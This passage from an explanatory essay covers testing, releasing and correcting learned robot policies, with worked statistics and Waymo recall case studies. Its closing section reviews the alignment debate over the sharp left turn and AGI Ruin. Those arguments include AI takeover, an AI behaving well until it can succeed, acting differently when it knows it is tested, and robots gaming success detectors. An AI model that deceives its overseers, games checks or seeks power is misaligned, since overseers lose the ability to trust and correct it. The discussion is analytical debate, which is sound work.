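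Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test that also gives credit for partial progress. It keeps a running score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of attempts, the software multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the software sets from earlier results. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. If only the new policy succeeds, X grows by half, and if only the old one succeeds, X halves. If both do equally well, X stays the same. The test declares an improvement when X reaches 20, which would take eight wins without a loss. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the engineers look.

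This method needed up to 70 percent fewer attempts than fixed-size tests when evaluated on records of more than 4,500 real attempts. Giving partial credit for progress speeds up the decision, but a policy can make more progress on average and still complete fewer tasks, so a company should also check how many tasks it completes.

Comparing many versions is harder. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so an overall error limit of 10 percent, split evenly, leaves less than 0.5 percent for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving more of this allowance to the pairs that look easiest to separate. Once a pair is decided, its allowance goes to the remaining pairs. This reduced the number of real attempts by up to half.

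The method was also applied to seven policies from RoboArena. After 5,106 attempts, it identified the worst two but couldn't separate the other five, whose average progress ranged from 40 to 46 percent. The public leaderboard's method ranked all seven anyway, and its order changed as more results came in. A company that always installs the top-ranked version may therefore be choosing partly by luck.

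### What an update can break

Training on a new task can erase an old one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on real robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of five one-armed tasks in turn and scored each task from 0 to 100 by the steps the robot completed. They then calculated the average change on the earlier tasks:

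[1/(K − 1)] Σ (c_final − c_learned)

where K is the number of tasks, c_learned is the score just after training on a task, and c_final is the score after training on the last one. The result was −81. On average, the first four tasks had fallen from 99 to 18, and hanging up a cup had fallen to 0. The newest task, pushing a box, scored 85, so a test of that task alone would have made the update look successful. On five two-armed tasks, the average drop was 69 points.

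The remedy was to keep training the model on some of the old data. When a fifth of the training batches came from earlier demonstrations, the average score across all five tasks was 97.2, for both the one-armed and the two-armed sets. Scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points when only 5 percent of batches came from old data. When half did, the robot kept its old skills but learned new tasks less well. SOP also keeps the share of old demonstrations at a fifth or more.

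*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results, though it sounds more optimistic. In one set of simulated tasks, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 lost about 75 percentage points of success on earlier tasks when trained without old data, and less than one point when trained with it. The study also found that a little fine-tuning quickly restored skills that the model seemed to have lost. Repairing a regression may therefore take little extra training, if someone notices it.

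Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation. Imitation raises the probability of the recorded action even if the model would almost never have chosen it, which can require large changes. Reinforcement learning on a policy's own attempts mostly adjusts the probability of actions it already takes. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), VLAs that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning forgot little, but they forgot severely when the researchers switched to supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting, though in models that answer questions about images rather than in robots. Engineers therefore shouldn't rely on the training method to protect old skills.

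A robot can also lose abilities that its movement tests don't measure. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a vision-language model only on robot data, and the model's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Guessing would score far higher on these yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised many of the objects. A household robot that has to follow unusual instructions may need some of the general knowledge that such training damages.

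A good average can hide a regression on a single task. In the Toyota study, fine-tuned policies did better overall than policies trained from scratch on a single task. But in simulation, the fine-tuned policy was substantially worse at turning a cup upside down than the general model it started from. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

Short tests can also miss a drop in performance. Suppose an update lowers the success rate at folding T-shirts from 95 to 85 percent. The new version would still fold all ten shirts in about one of every five ten-shirt tests. Testing 100 old skills 50 times each would take 5,000 attempts, and if each skill's test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about five unchanged skills would appear to have got worse. Engineers could test every skill briefly, then run longer tests on the ones that look suspicious and the ones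 whose failure would do most harm.

### Replacing real attempts with predictions

Simulators and world models could make these tests much cheaper if their scores matched those of real robots. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that generates a video of the predicted results of a robot's actions, which GPT-5 then marks as a success or a failure. For six policies from RoboArena, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, out of a maximum of 1. However, the model received the sequence of actions for each session. If these were recorded during the real runs, the policies still had to run on real robots before the model could make its predictions.

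Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between another world model's scores and real results for six RoboArena policies. Those policies had similar real scores, which makes their order hard to predict, but a company comparing an update with the previous version will usually see similar scores too. For a towel-folding task, the team trained a world model on recordings of the robot playing with objects, and the correlation rose to 0.89. Even then, the predictions reduced the number of real attempts only from 204 to 195.

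Conventional simulators have had some success at ranking policies. *LocoManiLab* (2026) ranked three humanoid policies in the same order in simulation and in real tests. But with only three policies, a random ranking would match one time in six.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a few real attempts with many simulated ones. In a simple version, engineers test some scenes in both simulation and reality and use the difference in success rates as a correction. If a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes, but its success rate is 10 percentage points lower in reality on the 50 scenes tested both ways, the corrected estimate is 80 percent. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the 50 real attempts.

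All of these studies compare predictions with tests that researchers ran. They don't show how well a laboratory score predicts a robot's performance in a customer's home over several months, which is what a company needs to know before a release.

### Measures that mislead

Autonomy, the share of working time without human control, doesn't measure how serious a failure is. Seventeen minutes of help lower it by the same amount whether the operator is straightening sleeves or clearing up broken glass. If the robot breaks a glass and carries on before anyone takes over, its autonomy doesn't fall.

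The number of interventions has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the operators as well as the robot. If inattentive operators notice half as many mistakes, interventions fall by half even though the policy hasn't improved. Interventions also fall if a company assigns more robots to each operator or tells staff to wait longer before stepping in.

A company can check for missed mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the attempts in which nobody intervened. Suppose operators intervened in 200 of 10,000 attempts, and reviewers find 5 missed mistakes in a sample of 500 of the other attempts. That suggests about 98 missed mistakes among all 9,800 attempts without an intervention, so the operators caught only about two thirds of the mistakes. If the company repeats this review after an update, it can tell whether interventions fell because the policy improved or because operators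 missed more mistakes.

Success rates can mislead as well, especially under a time limit. In the Toyota study, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. Operators let the real attempts run until they judged them finished, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time even if the robot was about to succeed. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. A slow robot that only needs more time can therefore score the same as a clumsy one. Reporting success rates at several time limits would distinguish them.

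A success rate also leaves out partial progress and errors such as collisions. In *RoboEval* (2025), three policies for lifting a tray all had a success rate of zero, but they completed 35 to 48 percent of the task. Across the paper's tasks, robots dropped objects or let them slip, and collided with themselves, more often under every policy than under human control. A release test should record such events separately, and a company might reject an update that makes a robot fold more shirts but also hit the table more often.

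### Releasing in stages

No practical test covers everything that customers' robots will meet, so some of the testing has to happen during the release. A company can first run the new version in the background on robots that the old version still controls, and compare the movements that the two versions output. This is safe and can expose obvious faults, but it can't show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new version.

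The company can then install the update on a small group of robots. In the earlier example of 1,000 laundry robots that each fold 100 shirts a day, it might start with ten. If the update doubles the rate of ordinary failures from 5 to 10 percent, the ten robots will have about 100 failures on the first day instead of 50, so the problem will be clear. A serious failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts would occur about once every ten days in this group, compared with about ten times a day across the whole fleet.

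The ten robots would need a month to complete 30,000 attempts without a failure. A group of 100 would need three days, but an unexpected fault would affect ten times as many customers. The company can reduce the risk by enlarging the group gradually and keeping people close to the first robots.

The first robots to get the updated policy should be chosen at random from many sites, since ten robots in one laundry share the same lamps, tables and garments. Other robots should keep running the old version, as in Humanoid's training runs, to show whether the work has become easier.

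Staging doesn't work with the fastest fleet systems, which send each new version to every robot within minutes. A company could still let a small test fleet learn continuously and run the full sequence of tests on one version chosen from it each week.

The team releasing the update should decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version. For ordinary failures, it could use a sequential test to check for evidence that the update is worse. A single serious failure may be enough to stop the release while engineers investigate.

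To return to an earlier policy, engineers need to restore the policy along with its matching camera settings and the scale that converts its outputs into movements. Zhu and colleagues found that policies did worse when the scale differed from the one used in training. If engineers restore the old policy but keep the new scale, the robot may reach too far or not far enough.

Recordings from the withdrawn version also remain in the training data. They are useful if its failures are labeled correctly. But if the update went wrong because a detector mistook hidden sleeves for folded ones, training on those wrong labels again could reproduce the fault in the next version. Engineers should therefore tag each recording with the version number of the policy that produced it, so they can find and relabel that batch before training again.

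## Harm done before a correction arrives

A staged release limits how many robots can make a new mistake, but at least one robot has to make it before it can be corrected, and retraining can't undo a broken glass or a cut hand. Until a correction arrives, people's safety depends on the limits built into the robot and on the company's readiness to stop its fleet.

### Limits on force, speed and space

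Robots that practise tasks involving contact often use impedance control. The software makes the arm move as if a spring and a shock absorber connected the gripper to its target position, which the policy sets. The force on the gripper is about

F = ke + dv

where e is the gripper's distance from the target, v is the rate at which that distance changes, k is the stiffness of the spring, and d is the strength of the damping. If k is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy sets a target 10 centimetres below a tabletop, the gripper presses on the table with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. The controller in *SERL* also caps e. With a cap of 1 centimetre, the steady force could not exceed 10 newtons, however bad the target.

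The effect of a force depends on what the robot is holding. Ten newtons from a padded finger hardly matters, while the same force behind the tip of a kitchen knife may break the skin. A robot can also cause harm without applying any force, by opening its gripper while holding a glass above a tiled floor or by pouring coffee over someone's hand.

A moving arm can also hit someone hard before the spring has any effect. The energy of the impact is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits a robot to that lower speed when a person steers it with hand controls in reduced-speed mode.

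The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated rules on contact with people from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that gave a force limit for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for clamping a hand and 65 for the face. Engineers have to assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, because a robot that is safe with an empty gripper may not be safe holding a screwdriver. This suits a factory, where the parts are known, but a household robot picks up new objects every day, and nobody can assess all of them in advance. ISO 13482, a separate standard for personal care robots, also relies on engineers to foresee the hazards.

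Limits on the workspace have a similar weakness. SiLRI and ENPIRE kept their robot arms inside a small region during training. This protects everything outside the region from the arm, but not from objects the robot drops or throws, and it doesn't protect a person who reaches in. A robot that moves around a home has no fixed region to stay in.

### Stops, filters and actions with no way back

A person with an emergency stop can prevent only some of the remaining harm. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres while an operator takes one second to react. Stopping can be dangerous too, because a humanoid that loses power falls over. In 2025, an ISO group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance.

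Engineers can also train a safety filter to predict danger and intervene automatically. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues trained a second Q-function to estimate the risk of breaking a safety rule:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γQ_risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the robot is breaking the rule now and 0 otherwise. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. Suppose γ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot will certainly hit something unless it changes course. Seven steps before the collision, the estimate is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, which is still below the threshold. One step later it is 0.53, and the recovery policy takes over with six steps left. At ten steps a second, that gives it 0.6 seconds to act, which may be enough for a light arm but not for a heavy one.

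On a real robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the best alternative. However, it first had to learn from recorded violations. Engineers can safely record an arm bumping into foam blocks, but not an arm injuring someone. If the recordings contain nothing like a blouse touching a heater, its estimate of that risk is a guess. WHIRL needs no recorded accidents because it predicts when the operator will take over, but this means it learns only about dangers that the operator reacts to.

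Another approach is to avoid situations that the robot can't undo. *Leave No Trace* also used the value function of its reset policy to estimate whether the robot could return to its starting state. If the estimate showed that it might be unable to, the robot abandoned the attempt and reset while it still could. The tests were in simulation, where failing to return does no damage. A real robot would have to get into some irreversible situations to learn which ones they are.

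A robot that refused every irreversible action couldn't do many useful tasks, such as cracking an egg, cutting a thread or pouring a drink. If engineers exempted these actions, the check would no longer stop the robot from cracking an egg over the floor. The check therefore gives the least protection against permanent damage, much as the benefit of corrections in DAgger depends on mistakes being recoverable.

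### How many failures happen before the fix

Since all of these measures miss something, a company needs to know how many times a new kind of failure will happen before the policy can be corrected. Suppose the failure occurs with probability p in each robot-hour, N robots work around the clock, and someone notices each occurrence with probability q. A fix takes D hours from the first time someone notices, and the fleet keeps running in the meantime.

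On average, 1/q occurrences happen up to and including the first one that someone notices. If people notice half of them, that is two. The fleet as a whole then produces Np failures an hour for D more hours, so the expected total is

1/q + NpD

Suppose p = 0.00001 (one failure in 100,000 robot-hours), q = 0.5 and D = 72. The average time until someone notices a failure is 1/(Npq).

| Robots | Average time until someone notices | Failures if the fleet keeps running | Failures if it pauses after 4 hours | Failures if it pauses at once |
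|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 hours | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 9.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 2 hours | 74 | 6 | 2 |

The company with the largest fleet discovers the problem 100 times as fast as the company with the smallest, but it has 27 times as many failures. Each owner is still safer with a robot from the larger fleet, which has 0.74 failures per 1,000 robots instead of 2.7. The public faces more total harm because many more robots are running during the three days the fix takes. When fixing a problem takes longer than noticing it, most of the failures happen after the company knows about it.

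Pausing the fleet removes those failures but can't reduce the first term, 1/q. If people notice only one failure in 20, an average of 20 will happen before anyone starts on a fix, whether the fleet has 1,000 robots or 100,000. Even perfect detection leaves one failure, which is too many if it kills someone, so the protection has to come from a lower p. A safety filter that stopped 95 percent of these failures would cut the total for 100,000 robots from 74 to 5.6, if it caught new kinds of failure as well as familiar ones.

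A pause loses ND robot-hours of work and prevents NpD failures. That is 1/p robot-hours lost per prevented failure, or 100,000 in this example, regardless of the fleet's size. If an hour of work is worth $5, the pause is worthwhile when a failure does more than $500,000 of damage. A serious injury probably meets that threshold, and a broken wine glass does not. If the failure happens only when robots handle glass, and they spend 2 percent of their time on that, stopping only the glass work reduces the loss to 2,000 robot-hours per prevented failure.

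### Waymo and the school buses

Few fleets are large enough to test this model. The best documented is that of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. The comparison is useful because the fleet shares software that Waymo corrects from experience on the road. However, a robotaxi runs a large driving system with learned parts, not a VLA, and Waymo has not said whether the fixes described here involved retraining.

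US drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' violations of this rule to a software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. The update could cause this feature to wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, making the car drive on.

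Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on October 30, and the company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10, after the fix was in place. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

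The last car was updated 56 days after the first known case, and the cars kept driving during that time, so D was 1,344 hours, not 72. Part of the delay came from working out that separate events had a common cause, a process represented in the model as a single moment of noticing.

People outside the company noticed too. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of a media report from Atlanta, and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. In Austin, Texas, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had put on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a city without such cameras, q would probably be much lower.

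Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a November 20 letter from the school district to Waymo, lists 19 passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. One car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If they were all on the road day and night, p was about 0.000045 per car-hour, and the model predicts 12 more passes in Austin during the 56 days. The prediction is consistent with the district's count, but this is a weak test because p was calculated from that count.

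The model fails at the next step because it assumes that the fix works. Five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, but that can't explain the later violations. In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations came afterwards, and by mid-January the total was 24.

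One of these had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers correctly stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A human check meant to catch the software's errors had overridden a correct decision. Five cars with human drivers also passed the same bus.

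It is hard to tell how much the fix helped. Austin recorded five more passes in the eight weeks after the letter, compared with the 12 expected at the earlier rate. But if about three of those weeks were school holidays, the expected number falls to 7.5, and a drop to five could easily be chance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would settle much of this question.

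In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, but the monthly rate may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while the later period could be almost a year. If 40 percent of incidents fell in the first two months and 60 percent in the next ten, the monthly rate would have dropped by 70 percent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

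A fix that may not work adds to the expected harm. If each attempt at a fix succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves the failure rate unchanged, the expected total becomes

(1/q + NpD)/s

When s is 0.5, failures rise from 74 to 148 in the fleet of 100,000 robots, and from two to four in a fleet that pauses immediately each time.

### What pausing changed

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. The district's transport director said Waymo disagreed with the request. Over five school days, the pause would have kept each car off the road for about 41 hours a week. With 200 cars, Waymo would have lost around 5,400 car-hours of driving for each pass the pause prevented.

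Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a pass ends in a collision, and none had. Human drivers also made the great majority of passes. Austin buses record a little over 7,000 a year, while Waymo's cars, at their current rate, would make about 54 in a 36-week school year. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, a complete pause could move passengers into ordinary cars and cause more injuries than it prevented. But pausing only during school hours would give up much less of that benefit, and the children near the buses had not agreed to take the risk.

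Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a second case, in which the company did pause some driving. In six events in April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

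The pauses kept cars out of these zones while engineers worked, but the failures returned after each restart. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips elsewhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it had no final remedy, so the only protection was keeping the cars off freeways.

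These events also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. In the model, failures are independent, but cars with the same software that meet the same cones on the same night are likely to make the same mistake. If failures come in groups of m, and someone notices each group with probability q, about m/q failures happen before anyone can respond. With groups of seven and perfect detection, that is seven failures instead of one. A company can reduce m with software that keeps all its cars off a road as soon as one reports trouble there.

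Operating limits are useful even before engineers understand a failure. When Waymo's cars were found to slow and then drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. NHTSA (2026) recorded these changes as an interim remedy while a permanent one was in development. This works because Waymo owns its cars and can withdraw them from a road or a storm within hours. A company that sells household robots could also send out a restriction, such as a ban on handling glass, but its customers would have to accept that the robot they bought can no longer do that task.

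### Injuries on the record

None of the Waymo incidents above injured anyone, so they show only how often dangerous situations arose. Injuries are rarer and harder to attribute. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. The agency's account doesn't establish that the software made a mistake, and a human driver might have hit the child too.

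In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision as an impact from the side, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company paused its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that a similar crash could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the mileage Waymo's fleet was covering in late 2025, that would be once every 5 to 50 weeks. Pausing could prevent another such crash, but Cruise could not use what it learned from this one to protect the woman who was hit.

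There appears to be no public, well-documented case of a learned policy on a robot arm or humanoid injuring someone. The emergency stops during plug-insertion practice in *HiL-ResRL* are closer to near misses, and they were expected in that laboratory. The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety because so few of these robots work near the public. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year without a serious injury, the 3/n rule would exclude only serious-injury rates above 1.5 per million robot-hours. At that rate, 100,000 robots working the same number of hours each would cause 300 serious injuries a year.

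## The argument that feedback corrects failures before they become dangerous

Broken glasses and passed school buses are minor examples of a larger worry about AI. Some researchers fear that a much more capable system will behave well in training and then, in situations that training did not cover, pursue something its developers never wanted. The argument that feedback corrects failures before they become dangerous is a response to this worry.

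### The argument at its strongest

Pessimists often compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet, rich food, because such food was scarce and helped them survive and have children. The environment then changed within a few generations, as shops began to sell ice cream and contraception let people have sex without having children. People kept their old desires, which no longer served the same purpose, because natural selection works far too slowly to have changed them yet.

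People who make the feedback argument accept this history but think AI developers are in a much better position. Developers can watch an AI in its new environment, see where it goes wrong and install a corrected version within hours. At one update a day, a company could make about 7,300 corrections in a 20-year human generation.

Developers can also choose what to correct, whereas natural selection acts on a harmful habit only if it affects how many children people raise. An engineer who sees a robot trap a sleeve can start training on that failure the same day. On this view, some failures in unfamiliar situations are normal and even useful, because they supply the data for the fix. If milder failures usually come before serious ones, developers will have a fix before the problem becomes dangerous.

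Some evidence from robotics supports this argument. Physical Intelligence removed a known mistake with shirt collars in two rounds of practice, and the fastest fleets deploy new versions of a policy within minutes.

### What the optimists wrote

The argument combines ideas from several texts, none of which makes the whole argument. Much of the debate concerns the sharp left turn, a scenario Nate Soares described in 2022. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which Soares guesses that an AI will at some point start to generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering. He also guesses that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will prove shallow and fail at the same time.

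Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. What animals learn is lost when they die, but culture allowed people to pass some of their learning on. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times as fast as it did through evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden gains for AI.

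Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and deployed them in another. Each person learns anew from their own surroundings, so ancestral and modern people are separate "training runs". By analogy, a robot trained in a laundry will behave differently from one trained in a kitchen, but that difference doesn't show how the laundry robot would perform if it were moved to the kitchen.

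This removes one reason for pessimism, but Pope does not claim that updates during deployment fix failures. Pope comes closest when discussing two ways AI could improve very fast, by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. Pope thinks both would probably leave room for "iteration and experimentation", and notes in a footnote that evolution does not intervene when a person is learning the wrong things.

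Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that a historical case can still be evidence after it has been explained, since otherwise people would have to discard most historical comparisons. The dispute over evolution matters less for robots because engineers have direct evidence that trained systems can fail in new conditions. One spill-cleaning policy failed most of the time when the towel and mug were different. It is harder to know whether people can always correct such failures in time.

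Nora Belrose and Pope made a broader case in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023) quotes its main claims in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Developers can run an experiment on an AI, reset its memory and repeat the experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person. They can also adjust all of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plan to harm people would not survive training, because gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights to improve performance, would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for more useful work.

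Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, answers that having a model's weights is far from understanding them, and that understanding may come too late. Pope replied that developers can train a system effectively without knowing how it works inside. The robot results support Pope on this point, at least for faults that people can score. RECAP improved a large model without anyone having to interpret its weights.

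A third text, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), comes closer to the feedback argument. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, but he expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so good behaviour would never have to persist through a single very large increase in ability.

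He also prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because breeders select deliberately for the traits they want. He thinks that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people ran the process carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano nevertheless doubts that feedback will be enough. People usually solve technical problems by building things and fixing what fails, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. Waymo's passengers, for instance, could have a good ride whether or not the company had solved its problem with school buses.

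### When feedback hides the problem

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) concedes that people will probably survive if they can see what goes wrong with AI and try again, and concludes that the danger lies mainly in cases where this process breaks down. If Wentworth is right, a long record of successful repairs is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the repairs come from cases where the process worked.

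This argument can fail if training hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings does the same thing. It fixes some problems but also favours any behaviour whose faults people systematically overlook. This can happen even if the AI is not clever and does not intend to deceive anyone. The hypothetical robot that hid crumpled sleeves from its success detector is an example.

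The best reply is that developers can check success with a second measure that training does not use. The executive could survey customers, and a laundry could unfold a random sample of shirts. With FIND, people's judgments at the end of training were close to the automatic detector's, so serious cheating was unlikely. This works as long as the second check can detect what the first one missed. For example, a second camera pointing at the same side of a shirt would miss the same defects on the other side.

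Wentworth's other examples are harder to answer because nobody knows what to measure. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home, and it works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily become a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage took decades of widespread use to appear, so a laboratory test could not have revealed it. A household robot could cause a milder form of slow harm. If it fetched and carried everything for an elderly owner, every task might be labelled a success while the owner gradually lost the strength to walk.

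Christiano thinks another AI could tell people which questions to ask, since checking an idea is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Wentworth replies with the example of a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, another says that the ritual lets people see distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right.

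In robotics, checking whether a task succeeded can be far easier than training a robot to do it, but only with the right information. A person can tell whether an earbud is seated by touching it, but Gemini 3.7 Flash could not tell from pictures. Developers may not know in advance what information they need.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known objection, in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that some mistakes leave no second chance. At some level of ability, an AI could overpower people if its aims were wrong, so the first attempt to operate such a system has to succeed. Yudkowsky allows that people might be able to solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, but doubts that they will get either.

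Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by studying weaker systems, which will fail in smaller ways. He also expects a system that can do something extraordinary to come after systems that could do something slightly less impressive, because training constantly rewards AIs for showing what they can do.

A simple calculation shows how much such forerunners could help. Suppose the mild form of a failure happens k times as often as the serious form, and people notice each mild case with probability q. If they fix the problem immediately after noticing one, the chance that a serious case happens first is

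1/(1 + kq)

Suppose a failure has 100 mild cases for every serious one, and people notice half of the mild ones. If the first case they notice leads to an immediate, working fix, the chance of a serious case before the fix is about 2 percent. If they notice only one mild case in 100, the chance rises to 50 percent. Delays and failed fixes raise it further. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company had installed its fix.

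The calculation also treats k as a fixed property of the failure. That is reasonable for a glass slipping out of a gripper, since small slips are more common than falls, but it may not be for an AI that understands its situation. A system that wanted something its developers would oppose would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so there might be few or no mild cases.

Christiano's point about impressive predecessors does not fully answer this. Training may force an AI to reveal its abilities, but an AI can perform well in training whatever its aims are. His better answer is that researchers can provoke deceptive behaviour in today's systems and study it in advance. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that researchers won't be able to convince a smart enough AI that a simulated world is the real one, where it could take over. The experiments would then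 show only how the AI behaves when it knows it is being tested.

In a passage Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky also objects that "reality hits back" when an AI has a false belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects them, but not when its aims are wrong and its behaviour still scores well. For example, a robot that misjudges the position of a sleeve will fail to grasp it and be corrected, but one that has learned to make shirts look folded to the camera gets no correction as long as they look folded.

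Optimists reply that people can correct failures themselves, just as breeders act against aggression in dogs without waiting for nature to punish it. Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts that none of the advances would seriously damage any of the methods. The forecast covers 88 combinations, and Pope himself says it is very important to measure how much the advances interfere with the methods. Most of the advances made training cheaper or more efficient, so they are a mild test of whether the methods would keep working if an AI became far more capable than its supervisors.

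### Systems that keep learning

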